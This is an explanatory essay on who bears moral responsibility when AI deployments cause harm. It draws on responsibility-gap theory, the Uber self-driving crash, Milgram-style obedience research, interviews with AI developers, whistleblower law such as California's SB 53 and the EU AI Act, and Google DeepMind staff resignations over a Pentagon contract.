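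Suppose the safeguards then fail and somebody gets hurt. A and C were wrong about the safeguards, and how much blame they deserve depends on how carefully they checked. B was right about them and opposed the release. C also opposed the release, but for a reason unrelated to the accident. If A and C were careful and the evidence was misleading, perhaps none of the three is to blame for how they voted.

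The puzzle looks hardest if we consider only the votes, but people may still be to blame for other things. If the reviewers saw the table, they could see that most of them opposed the release, and any of them could have said so. Someone had also given them a procedure that left out their overall views.

### Formal work on responsibility gaps

Researchers in logic and computer science have recently tried to define exactly who is responsible for a group's decision. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible for a bad outcome if that person could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. A responsibility gap occurs when the outcome happens and no one could have prevented it alone, and diffusion occurs when more than one person could have.

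If the three reviewers vote at the same time, there is a gap, because any two of them can outvote the third. If they instead vote in the order A, B, C, and each knows the earlier votes, C could stop the release by rejecting the safeguards, because A has approved them and B has rejected them. By this definition C alone is responsible. But C thought the safeguards were adequate, and it would be strange to blame C for not lying. If the order is B, A, C, A and C each had the power to stop the release, so there is diffusion.

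A gap in responsibility can remain even when people make decisions in turn. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose neither does, and DNA evidence later shows he was innocent. Neither could have guaranteed his survival, because the other could still have said no. A launch that goes ahead unless two executives both agree to delay it would have the same structure.

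In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov examine who is responsible for the gap itself. If no one on a conference committee was assigned to review a paper, no reviewer failed to do it, but the chair is responsible for not assigning it. They prove that when people each act once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible for the outcome, for the gap, for the lack of anyone responsible for the gap, or at some higher level. Similarly, Thompson suggests that investigators should ask who designed the organisation.

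Jiang and Naumov report a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that, in votes like the one above, a procedure without gaps must let a single person decide everything unless it makes different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome. Jiang and Naumov themselves show that checking a procedure for gaps is computationally very hard in general, even when everyone acts only once. A three-member review panel is small enough to check by hand, though.

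Their definition also measures power more than blame, as one of their examples shows. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time whatever its driver did at that point, while the uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on. The uncle is therefore responsible under their definition, and the lorry driver isn't. Most people would want to know why the lorry was following so closely. A gap in this technical sense is a good reason to change a procedure, but it doesn't prove everyone behaved well.

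### Why the company's responsibility does not excuse its staff

List and Pettit did not think that a company's responsibility excuses the people in it. People can be responsible for how they designed the organisation, for what they did as members, and for carrying out its decisions. Someone who carries out a decision is responsible to the extent that they could have refused, and the engineer could at least have refused to press the button.

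They did think that blaming only individuals can leave too much harm with no one held responsible. If no one could hold organisations responsible, people could arrange matters so that a company did harm while each of its members had a good excuse. Blaming only the company creates a problem too, because staff who know they will never be blamed have less reason to be careful.

Thompson thinks that organisations can be fined or condemned whether or not they are moral agents, and objects only when individuals aren't held responsible too. Punishing an organisation affects its members anyway, and individuals have to carry out any reforms. He criticises the commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks for deliberately not assigning individual blame. One of its chairmen later explained that if the report had criticised Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, newspapers would have written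 about nothing else. That worry is understandable for a political commission, but officials who read such a report learn less about what someone in their position should have done differently.

### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

Each of these three defences can make responsibility seem like a fixed amount divided among everyone involved, so that each person has less of it when more people take part. A group of philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and practitioners rejected this view in a statement begun at a workshop in March 2010 (Miller, 2011, *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*). Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, print the statement's five rules, which more than 50 people from nine countries had signed by then.

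Rule 1 holds people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact morally responsible for it and its foreseeable effects, a responsibility they share with others who do so or knowingly use it. Rule 2 says this shared responsibility "is not a zero-sum game", so one person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved. The other rules make users responsible for how they use an artifact, require everyone to consider the wider system of people and institutions around it, and forbid deceiving users about its foreseeable effects.

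Dividing compensation among more people reduces what each one owes, but it does not necessarily reduce each person's blame. If a court awards the injured user $900,000 and three defendants share the cost equally, each pays $300,000, and a fourth would reduce everyone's share. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, notes that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation. If two nurses both notice that a patient has the wrong medicine and both keep quiet, neither nurse's blame is halved because the other also kept quiet.

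Adding people can still change what each of them ought to do. An engineer who knows that a competent colleague is checking the medical answers may reasonably work on something else. The colleague's work changes the engineer's duties, which is different from reducing the blame for breaking them. Rule 2 also makes people answerable only for effects they could reasonably foresee, so a developer whose general-purpose tool ends up in a product they never heard of may have little to answer for.

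### Blaming the nearest person

People looking for one responsible individual may pick the wrong one. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents with automated systems and found that blame can fall on a person who had limited control over the system. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about the idea, mentions the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane, and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

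A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. American safety investigators found that the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and that the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

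Vasquez bore some blame, since watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever needs them, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching. She and the people who made those decisions were all at fault, and no one's fault reduces anyone else's. The crumple zone idea shouldn't be used to excuse everyone who was the last person to touch a system.

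AI companies could easily create jobs like hers. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn that AI agents can act faster than human overseers can intervene. If a company requires an employee to approve hundreds of an agent's actions an hour, that employee will be on record as having approved the one that deletes a customer's records. Porter and colleagues would call the assignment unfair from the start, because nobody could feasibly do the job properly.

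Such an employee and the engineer in the release example differ in what they knew and could do. The engineer had seen the failed test, had time to ask about it, and could have refused to deploy the model. A night-shift operator who started the same deployment from a checklist, with no access to test results, could have done very little. If the company dismissed that operator after the user's injury without changing its review procedure, it would be blaming the wrong person.

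## How do orders and divided work affect behaviour and blame?

Being given an order, or working among many colleagues, may make it easier for a person to do harm without making them any less to blame. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by asking volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks. More recently, researchers have asked AI developers what they feel responsible for.

### Milgram's shock experiments

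In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he told them was a study of learning. Each participant acted as a teacher, reading word pairs to a learner in another room and giving him what seemed to be a stronger shock for each mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but he screamed and eventually stopped responding. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter urged them to continue, using up to four set phrases.

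In the standard version, 25 of 40 participants went on to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan had expected roughly one person in a thousand to do so. Milgram also ran more than 20 other versions, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the results of 21 versions with 740 participants. Overall, 43.6% went to the end, but the rate depended heavily on the set-up:

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
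|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Two of these versions resemble office work. In one, the participant only read out the word pairs while an actor posing as a second teacher gave the shocks. Nearly all participants stayed to the end. They could have objected or left at any point, but someone else was doing the part that visibly caused pain.

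In the other, the participant worked with two more teachers, again actors, who refused in turn to go on. The experimenter then urged the participant to continue, and only four did. So working with others can make harm more likely or much less likely, depending on what they do. This gives some support to Glover's point that one person's refusal may encourage others to refuse.

Few of these people seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. When participants could set the voltage themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum (last row of the table).

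With only 40 people in each group, a difference of five or six between two versions could easily be chance, but the gaps between 4, 25 and 37 are too large for that. Haslam and colleagues also checked which features of the set-up mattered across all 21 versions and found reliable effects for eight, including whether someone else gave the shocks and whether fellow teachers refused. The prestige of the setting was not one of the eight, although 19 of 40 participants went to the end when Milgram moved the study from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport.

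### Why did they go on?

Historians who examined Milgram's archive have found troubling differences between his published account and what happened in the laboratory. For example, the experimenter sometimes went well beyond the four set phrases. It is also unclear how many participants believed the shocks were real. These problems make the exact percentages less trustworthy and make it harder to tell whether people were obeying, being persuaded or playing along.

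Milgram explained obedience by proposing that people under authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's will and do not feel fully responsible. After the experiment, he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Those who had refused to continue gave most of it to themselves. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. This fits poorly with Milgram's theory, which predicts that they would have given the experimenter most of it.

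Some psychologists therefore think the participants were "engaged followers", who continued because they believed in science and wanted the study to succeed. They point out that the first three phrases were fairly polite and usually worked, whereas the fourth, which told participants they had no choice, always led to a refusal. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with an online task modelled on Milgram's. In two studies, people continued longer when they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study did not find this difference.

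Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram's explanation. They note that participants divided the responsibility only afterwards, when they may have been blaming themselves. They add that the experimenter's fourth phrase contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time. They also report that people obeyed just as often in a study that the experimenter presented as commercial market research.

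Perhaps many participants obeyed because they dreaded a confrontation. Milgram noticed that people were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude. In versions where participants could stop without openly defying the experimenter, about 11% on average went to the end, compared with about 55% where stopping meant defying him directly. If embarrassment has this much effect, some engineers who would never tell a manager in person that a release is wrong might still say so in a written report.

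How much blame people deserve for obeying depends on why they obeyed. An engaged follower shares the experimenter's aims and has chosen to help, and someone who hurts a stranger to avoid an awkward moment has a poor excuse. The agentic state sounds more like a real excuse, because it suggests that people lose some control over what they are doing.

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so recent versions stop at the tenth switch, at 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski ran one in Poland with 80 people. They told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay. In the ordinary version, 36 of 40 reached 150 volts. The other 40 first taught the learner the material, which the researchers expected would make them feel more responsible for his mistakes. Of these, 31 reached 150 volts. The difference could be due to chance, but this group did need more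 prompting.

An earlier study, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, had 20 people in each group, and nearly all of them obeyed, even when they expected to take the learner's place and be shocked themselves. These studies suggest that Milgram's results were not limited to America in 1961, though they can't show how many people would go to 450 volts today.

### Do people feel less responsible under orders?

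People who say they were only following orders have an obvious motive to say so. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, looked for a measure that would be harder to fake. They relied on the fact that people perceive a shorter gap between a movement and its effect when they move voluntarily than when something else moves their body.

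Pairs of participants took turns as "agent" and "victim". In each of 60 rounds, the agent pressed one of two keys. One key earned the agent a little money by taking it from the victim or giving them a painful shock, and the other key did neither. The shocks were real this time, and the participants knew how they felt. In one condition the agent chose freely, and in the other the experimenter stood beside the agent and said which key to press. Each press produced a tone after a delay of up to 0.8 seconds, and the agent had to estimate the delay.

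Agents estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose for themselves and 437 when they followed orders. The estimate under orders was about the same as when their movement was passive, so in one respect, acting on an order seemed to feel like being moved passively. A second experiment found a similar difference, and the brain's early response to the tone was also weaker under orders.

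In the second experiment, Caspar and colleagues also asked participants how responsible they had felt. The average was 87% when they chose freely, 35% when they followed orders and 18% when their movement was passive, so participants following orders did not feel like mere instruments.

The order itself seemed to cause the change, since the estimates changed by about as much when the experimenter told people not to cause harm. An engineer who carries out harmless instructions all day would presumably be affected too. When a questionable instruction arrives, the engineer may already be used to feeling that the results are someone else's doing.

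*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested whether the responsibility people stop feeling under orders passes to whoever gives the order. In groups of three, 36 women took turns as commander, agent and victim. When asked, commanders said they felt 81.5% responsible, almost as much as agents who chose freely (89%) and about twice as much as agents under orders (41%). But the commanders' estimates of the delay were the same whether they had given the order or watched somebody else decide. They also ordered about 32 shocks in 60 rounds, compared with 29 when they pressed the key themselves, a small difference that was only just statistically significant.

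Managers often pass on decisions that other people made, as the manager in the release example passed on the panel's approval. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), each participant decided in some rounds whether to order a shock, and in other rounds only relayed the experimenter's order. While participants watched the victim's hand twitch, activity in brain regions linked to empathy was equally low in both roles, and lower than in people who had given the shock themselves in an earlier study. The comparison with that study is fairly weak because it involved different people, and only 23 participants in the new one provided usable scans.

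The effect on perceived time is not fully reliable. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, did not find it on average among 25 people tested in a brain scanner. A later study, *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, found it again. Orders have a much larger and more consistent effect on how responsible people say they feel. Even in the scanner study, ratings of responsibility fell by almost two-thirds under orders.

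Most participants in this research were university students. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* cautions that obedience probably matters less to students than to people such as soldiers, who live and work in a hierarchy. Employees are somewhere between students and soldiers. Unlike a student who ignores an experimenter, an employee who ignores a manager may lose a job, so orders at work could affect behaviour more than these experiments suggest.

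### Whom do observers blame?

In the late 1970s the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton argued that people judge someone by what they did and also by what a person in their role should have done. People expect a superior to foresee and prevent problems, so they may blame a superior who took no direct part. They tend to be more lenient towards a subordinate who followed instructions, because they expect subordinates to do so.

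If Hamilton is right, ordinary people judge somewhat like the courts in earlier sections. They would probably ask why the manager did not check for failed tests, and would judge the engineer mainly on the decision to deploy. But if the engineer's job includes testing, that role counts against them here too, because people expect a tester to speak up.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another human. In four online experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member team processing loans at a bank. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't show which member had caused it. Half the participants read that both members were human, and half that one was an AI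 system. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two.

Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points when the other team member was an AI system. In the experiment that compared viewpoints, people who imagined being on the team gave themselves 56 points alongside an AI system and 45 alongside a colleague. People who read about someone called Jo gave Jo 64 points alongside an AI system and 55 alongside a colleague. Participants were easier on themselves than on Jo, but the human's share was higher with an AI system in both cases.

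Nyilasy and colleagues explain this partly by how free each team member seemed to be. Participants saw the AI system as more constrained than the human, so they treated it rather like a subordinate under orders. This fits earlier research, in which people blamed someone less if orders or a narrow job limited what that person could do.

The slider had only two ends, so participants couldn't assign any responsibility to the people who built the AI system, the manager who set up the team, or the executive who decided how many loans it had to process in a day. The experiments can't show how people would divide blame across a whole company. They do suggest that an employee who works with an AI system may get blamed for its mistakes by default, which is the danger Elish described with her moral crumple zone. Nyilasy and colleagues give a similar warning about unfair blame, but acknowledge that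 their evidence comes from invented stories about one industry and that people may behave differently after a real mistake.

### What AI developers say about their own responsibility

Several teams have interviewed developers about these questions, and the earlier studies disagree about how much power developers have. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers are expected to consider how their systems might cause harm, but these engineers often thought that such questions were outside their agency, capability or responsibility. Some believed that the work belonged to the previous or next person in the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the result by saying that engineers tend to take responsibility only for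 the parts of a system they directly control.

Those three reasons have very different moral weight. An engineer who says "I can't change this" or "I don't know how to judge this" is claiming to lack power or knowledge, and may have an excuse if that is true. An engineer who says "this isn't my responsibility" is making a claim about duty, which can be mistaken even if the engineer sincerely believes it.

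Griffin and her colleagues interviewed 40 developers from around the world between February and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. They asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a system, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 could only refer the matter to a manager, and seven had no such authority. Three said they would step in to prevent harm even without permission. Most of these developers therefore had some power to act, at least formally, though they thought they had much less say once a system was in use.

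They had less help in deciding what was right. In the previous five years, 27 had been unsure about the ethical choice while working with a model or dataset. When asked where they had turned or would turn for advice, 15 mentioned colleagues and 11 mentioned managers. Nine said there was nowhere to go, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics.

In another earlier study, researchers interviewed 40 people who develop predictive software for American health care. In 28 of the interviews (70%), the developer said something that suggested moral engagement, but most of these remarks showed only awareness of a moral issue. Fewer developers went on to accept responsibility for it or mention something they could do. The researchers also found eight ways in which developers played down possible harms or placed responsibility for them elsewhere.

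People who do try to act may suffer for it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) studied technology company employees whose job was to promote ethical practice, and found that they often personally bore the risks of pushing for change. This was especially damaging for staff from marginalised backgrounds.

Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, reported a pattern that they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. All the engineers were aware of ethical problems with AI, whatever their experience or speciality, but their concerns rarely affected what their organisations did. The researchers identify five causes:

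- Engineers often work far from the people who use the product.
- Tools and checklists take the place of ethical judgement.
- Managers reward speed more than careful work.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements without training them to do it.

The earlier interviews could give the impression that developers mainly need to recognise their responsibilities. If the new study is right, many already do, and ethics training will not help much unless the organisation changes too. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) quotes Vlasceanu as saying that her interviewees worked in places where raising concerns "costs you professionally". These studies do not show that developers in general have become more aware since 2022, because each interviewed different people and asked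 different questions.

Describing developers as "without agency" may also excuse some of them too much. One engineer thought all the concerns were valid, but added, "I think none of them get raised." Unless someone raises a concern, nobody finds out whether management would have listened. An engineer who reported a fault and was overruled lacked the power to stop the release, but one who kept quiet because speaking up might delay a promotion had some power and chose not to use it. Such reluctance may also explain why Griffin found so many developers with the authority to pause or refer a project, since people can have authority they seldom dare to use.

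Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because similar problems occur in organisations that exist to do good. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They worked in the police, companies, research and support for survivors, and many were deeply committed to the cause. Yet their concerns about a system were often narrowed or postponed, or had no effect on the design. In this field, a moral problem can easily look like a technical one. For example, software may flag features of an escort's advertisement as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Someone who treats this only as a question of accuracy may overlook the people the police will question by mistake.

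Few of the developers in these studies seem to have worked for the companies that build the most advanced models. Only seven of the 40 people Griffin interviewed worked in the technology industry, and she asked all 40 not to discuss particular companies. The Manchester engineers came from technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic may have more influence than these developers, or face stronger pressure to release quickly. People who agree to an interview about ethics may be unusually interested in the subject, and they can describe themselves more favourably than their colleagues would. The Manchester team plans a larger survey, which should show how common the pattern it found is but will still depend on what engineers say about themselves.

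### Telling programmers that bias is not their job

In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) tested whether a narrow view of the job causes people to do less, which interviews can't show. Their experiment involved 263 programmers in the United States. Half read that leading experts considered a programmer's role to be technical, and that fairness was a matter for specialised teams, companies and governments. The other half read that the experts considered the role both technical and ethical, and that programmers shared responsibility for fairness.

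The programmers then rated how far they intended to correct bias in AI systems, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.72 for those who had read that this was not their job and 5.36 for those who had read that it was. Nearly all the difference came from programmers who were more comfortable with inequality between social groups, whose averages were 3.71 and 5.02. The more egalitarian programmers averaged about 5.6 or 5.7 whichever text they read.

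So a job description may matter most for people who have little other reason to care about a problem. The experiment took about five minutes and measured only intentions, and some participants may have repeated what the experts had supposedly said. The two texts differed in more than the job description, since one also predicted that AI systems would eventually be responsible for their own decisions. Even so, a company that tells its engineers to leave safety to another team should probably expect some of them to try less hard to fix the faults they find.

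### Is a weaker feeling of responsibility an excuse?

A person who felt 35% responsible was not necessarily 35% to blame. In these experiments, people under orders knew as much about the shocks as people who chose freely, and they had the same two keys. In the scanner study, both keys worked whatever the instruction was, and a few participants disobeyed. The order changed how people felt about the act, but they still had the knowledge and control on which blame usually depends. Caspar and colleagues note that legal defences based only on how voluntary an act felt are controversial.

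People can also feel more responsible than they are. Those who imagined working alongside an AI system held themselves more responsible, although nothing in the story suggested that they had done anything wrong. Some staff may feel no guilt about things they could have prevented, while more conscientious colleagues may feel guilty even when there was nothing they could have done.

In the standard version of Milgram's experiment, 15 of the 40 participants stopped, under the same pressure and with the same information as those who obeyed, so it was at least possible for ordinary people to refuse. This weakens the defence that it is unfair to blame anyone for doing what most people would do. The fact that a failing is common is better evidence that it was tempting than that it wasn't wrong. Milgram's results should still make people slower to assume that they would have behaved better.

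If orders impaired someone's judgement badly enough, that might be an excuse, as extreme exhaustion sometimes is. A change of about 60 milliseconds in a time estimate is very weak evidence of such an impairment. The effect of orders seems more like a known hazard, and people who know about a hazard can take precautions. A driver who knows that long motorways make her drowsy should plan a stop, and an engineer who knows that instructions dull the sense of responsibility could similarly decide beforehand which test results would make them question a release.

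Real ignorance or lack of power can excuse a person in a way that merely feeling less responsible cannot. The night-shift operator who worked from a checklist may have a full excuse, even if they feel terrible about the injured user. The engineer who saw the failed test does not have a full excuse, even if the release felt like somebody else's decision.

The same research strengthens the case for blaming the people who design the work. An executive who splits a release into steps so small that no one feels responsible for it, or who makes it embarrassing to object, can foresee that staff will raise fewer problems. The executive is to blame for making it so easy to keep quiet, though some of the staff may also be to blame for doing so.

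## What should a developer do who thinks a deployment is wrong?

A developer who thinks a deployment is wrong has more options than a participant in Milgram's experiment, who could only carry on or stop. The developer can object inside the company, refuse to work on the deployment, report it to an outside authority, or resign. These options are roughly in order of how drastic they are, so it usually makes sense to start with an objection. But someone who learns on Friday that a release on Saturday could kill people may have to go straight to a more drastic option.

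### Objecting and refusing

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, computing professionals should evaluate risks thoroughly and take extraordinary care with machine learning. Anyone who sees signs that a system could cause harm also has to report them, whether or not safety is part of their job. So the engineer in the release example has to report the failed test to someone who can act on it.

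A useful objection includes the evidence, the change that would resolve the problem, and a deadline for a decision. Objecting in writing takes more nerve than objecting in person, but a manager who has read, for example, that the model gives dangerous medical advice can no longer claim ignorance.

If the objection fails, the engineer can decline to do the work. The ACM code is less definite about refusing. It says people should normally challenge a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they do break it. It also says that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system. These provisions don't give employees a right to turn down an assignment.

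California's Labor Code bars employers from punishing someone for refusing to take part in something that would break the law. This would probably protect an engineer who refuses to tell customers falsely that a model passed every safety test, but not one who refuses to help with a lawful but risky release. The second engineer could ask to move to other work, or might reasonably defer to a review panel if it examined the model well.

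### Whom the law protects

The ACM code says that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing about a serious risk. It also warns that careless reports can do harm, and says that confidential evidence of wrongdoing should go only to appropriate authorities, which suggests that a developer should approach a regulator before a newspaper.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) protects some people who report dangers from the most advanced models. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, where a good-faith belief is enough.

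According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees when they report a violation of its requirements, but it protects only covered employees when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. If an evaluator who tests for bioweapon risks and a database engineer report the same lawful but catastrophic danger, the law clearly protects only the evaluator, although both have a general duty to warn people.

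The law also covers few kinds of danger. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Bad medical advice doesn't qualify, however many people it hurts. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the law would be little use to a developer who objected to a lawful military contract.

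Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticises the law's narrow definition of a covered employee and its lack of compensatory and punitive damages. Someone who loses their career for reporting a concern may therefore recover much less than they lost.

In the European Union, protection depends less on a person's job and extends to contractors and suppliers. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains, though some member states may be slow to adapt their own laws. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission's AI Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and give feedback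 within three months, which is too slow to stop a release planned for the next day. EU law also protects people who go public, but generally only if earlier reports achieved nothing or the danger is imminent.

A European report still has to concern a breach of the law. Many duties under the AI Act now apply, but an amendment in July changed the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Developers therefore need to check which rules are already in force. The Act does not cover systems that companies supply exclusively for military purposes.

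The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. The bill would protect employees and contractors, whatever their job, who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

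### Google's promises and the Pentagon agreement

Whistleblower law is least useful when an employee thinks a lawful contract is wrong. Several people at Google faced that problem in 2026.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, according to its co-founder Demis Hassabis. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, Google said it would not pursue further work on the project. It also published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

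The same year, DeepMind signed a public pledge not to support or take part in the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, also signed it personally.

In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that Google cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security. Hassabis later told an interviewer that the principles had not changed, because the basic rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That is hard to accept, because the 2018 list named things Google would refuse to do,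 and under the new version it can do them if the benefits seem large enough.

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to compromised foreign firms. OpenAI agreed to a deal, and in late April the press reported that Google had also signed one for "any lawful government purpose". Google's agreement reportedly states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

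### Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about three months trying to prevent this. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his campaign, which began in January after immigration agents shot dead two people in Minneapolis. At first he wanted Google to stop supplying the immigration agencies. On Dean's suggestion, he emailed Hassabis and the chief executives of Google and Google Cloud, and none of them replied.

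When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner changed his aim. He posted arguments in an internal discussion channel and, with a few friends, collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the same red lines. He then persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures made some Pentagon officials more wary of relying on the company. The objections may have had some effect, but they did not stop the deal.

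Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, partly during his holidays. It would have banned both targeting without appropriate human control and using AI to pick out individuals from bulk data, but allowed missile defence and logistics. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. He never received an assessment.

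He had no more success outside the company. At a conference in Paris, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, told members of his association that the association would try to poll them on a statement supporting Anthropic. The poll never took place, and Turner says the association's interim director gave changing reasons, including lack of time and the need for a better process.

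This is one participant's account, and Turner deliberately leaves out most of what people told him in private. But it shows that he tried less drastic options for months before he left the company on 9 June.

René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, also resigned, and his complaint became the headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified military work, resigned in October.

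Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left the same month. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined DeepMind in 2023 and first worked on routing electricity more efficiently. Google's contract with Israel's military made her question her role. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and did not return before her last day on 20 October. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea".

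Liguori also took a legal risk by speaking to reporters. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which she said her contract in principle forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She thought the public ought to know, and argued that stating facts is not criticism.

### The case for the agreement

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes checking that they comply with its AI principles. It said staff can raise concerns safely and that it has strict policies against retaliation. Management had told staff that giving the armed forces access to its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis argued that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can take the success of democratic values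 for granted.

A fuller defence would start from the fact that an elected government commands the armed forces, whereas Google's executives and research scientists are unelected. If every supplier could veto lawful operations, a few companies would have great power over national defence. Armed forces also use AI for tasks few people object to, such as translating documents and planning supplies. If careful companies refuse to sell, the Pentagon will buy from others. Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that Elon Musk's company xAI would have supplied it anyway.

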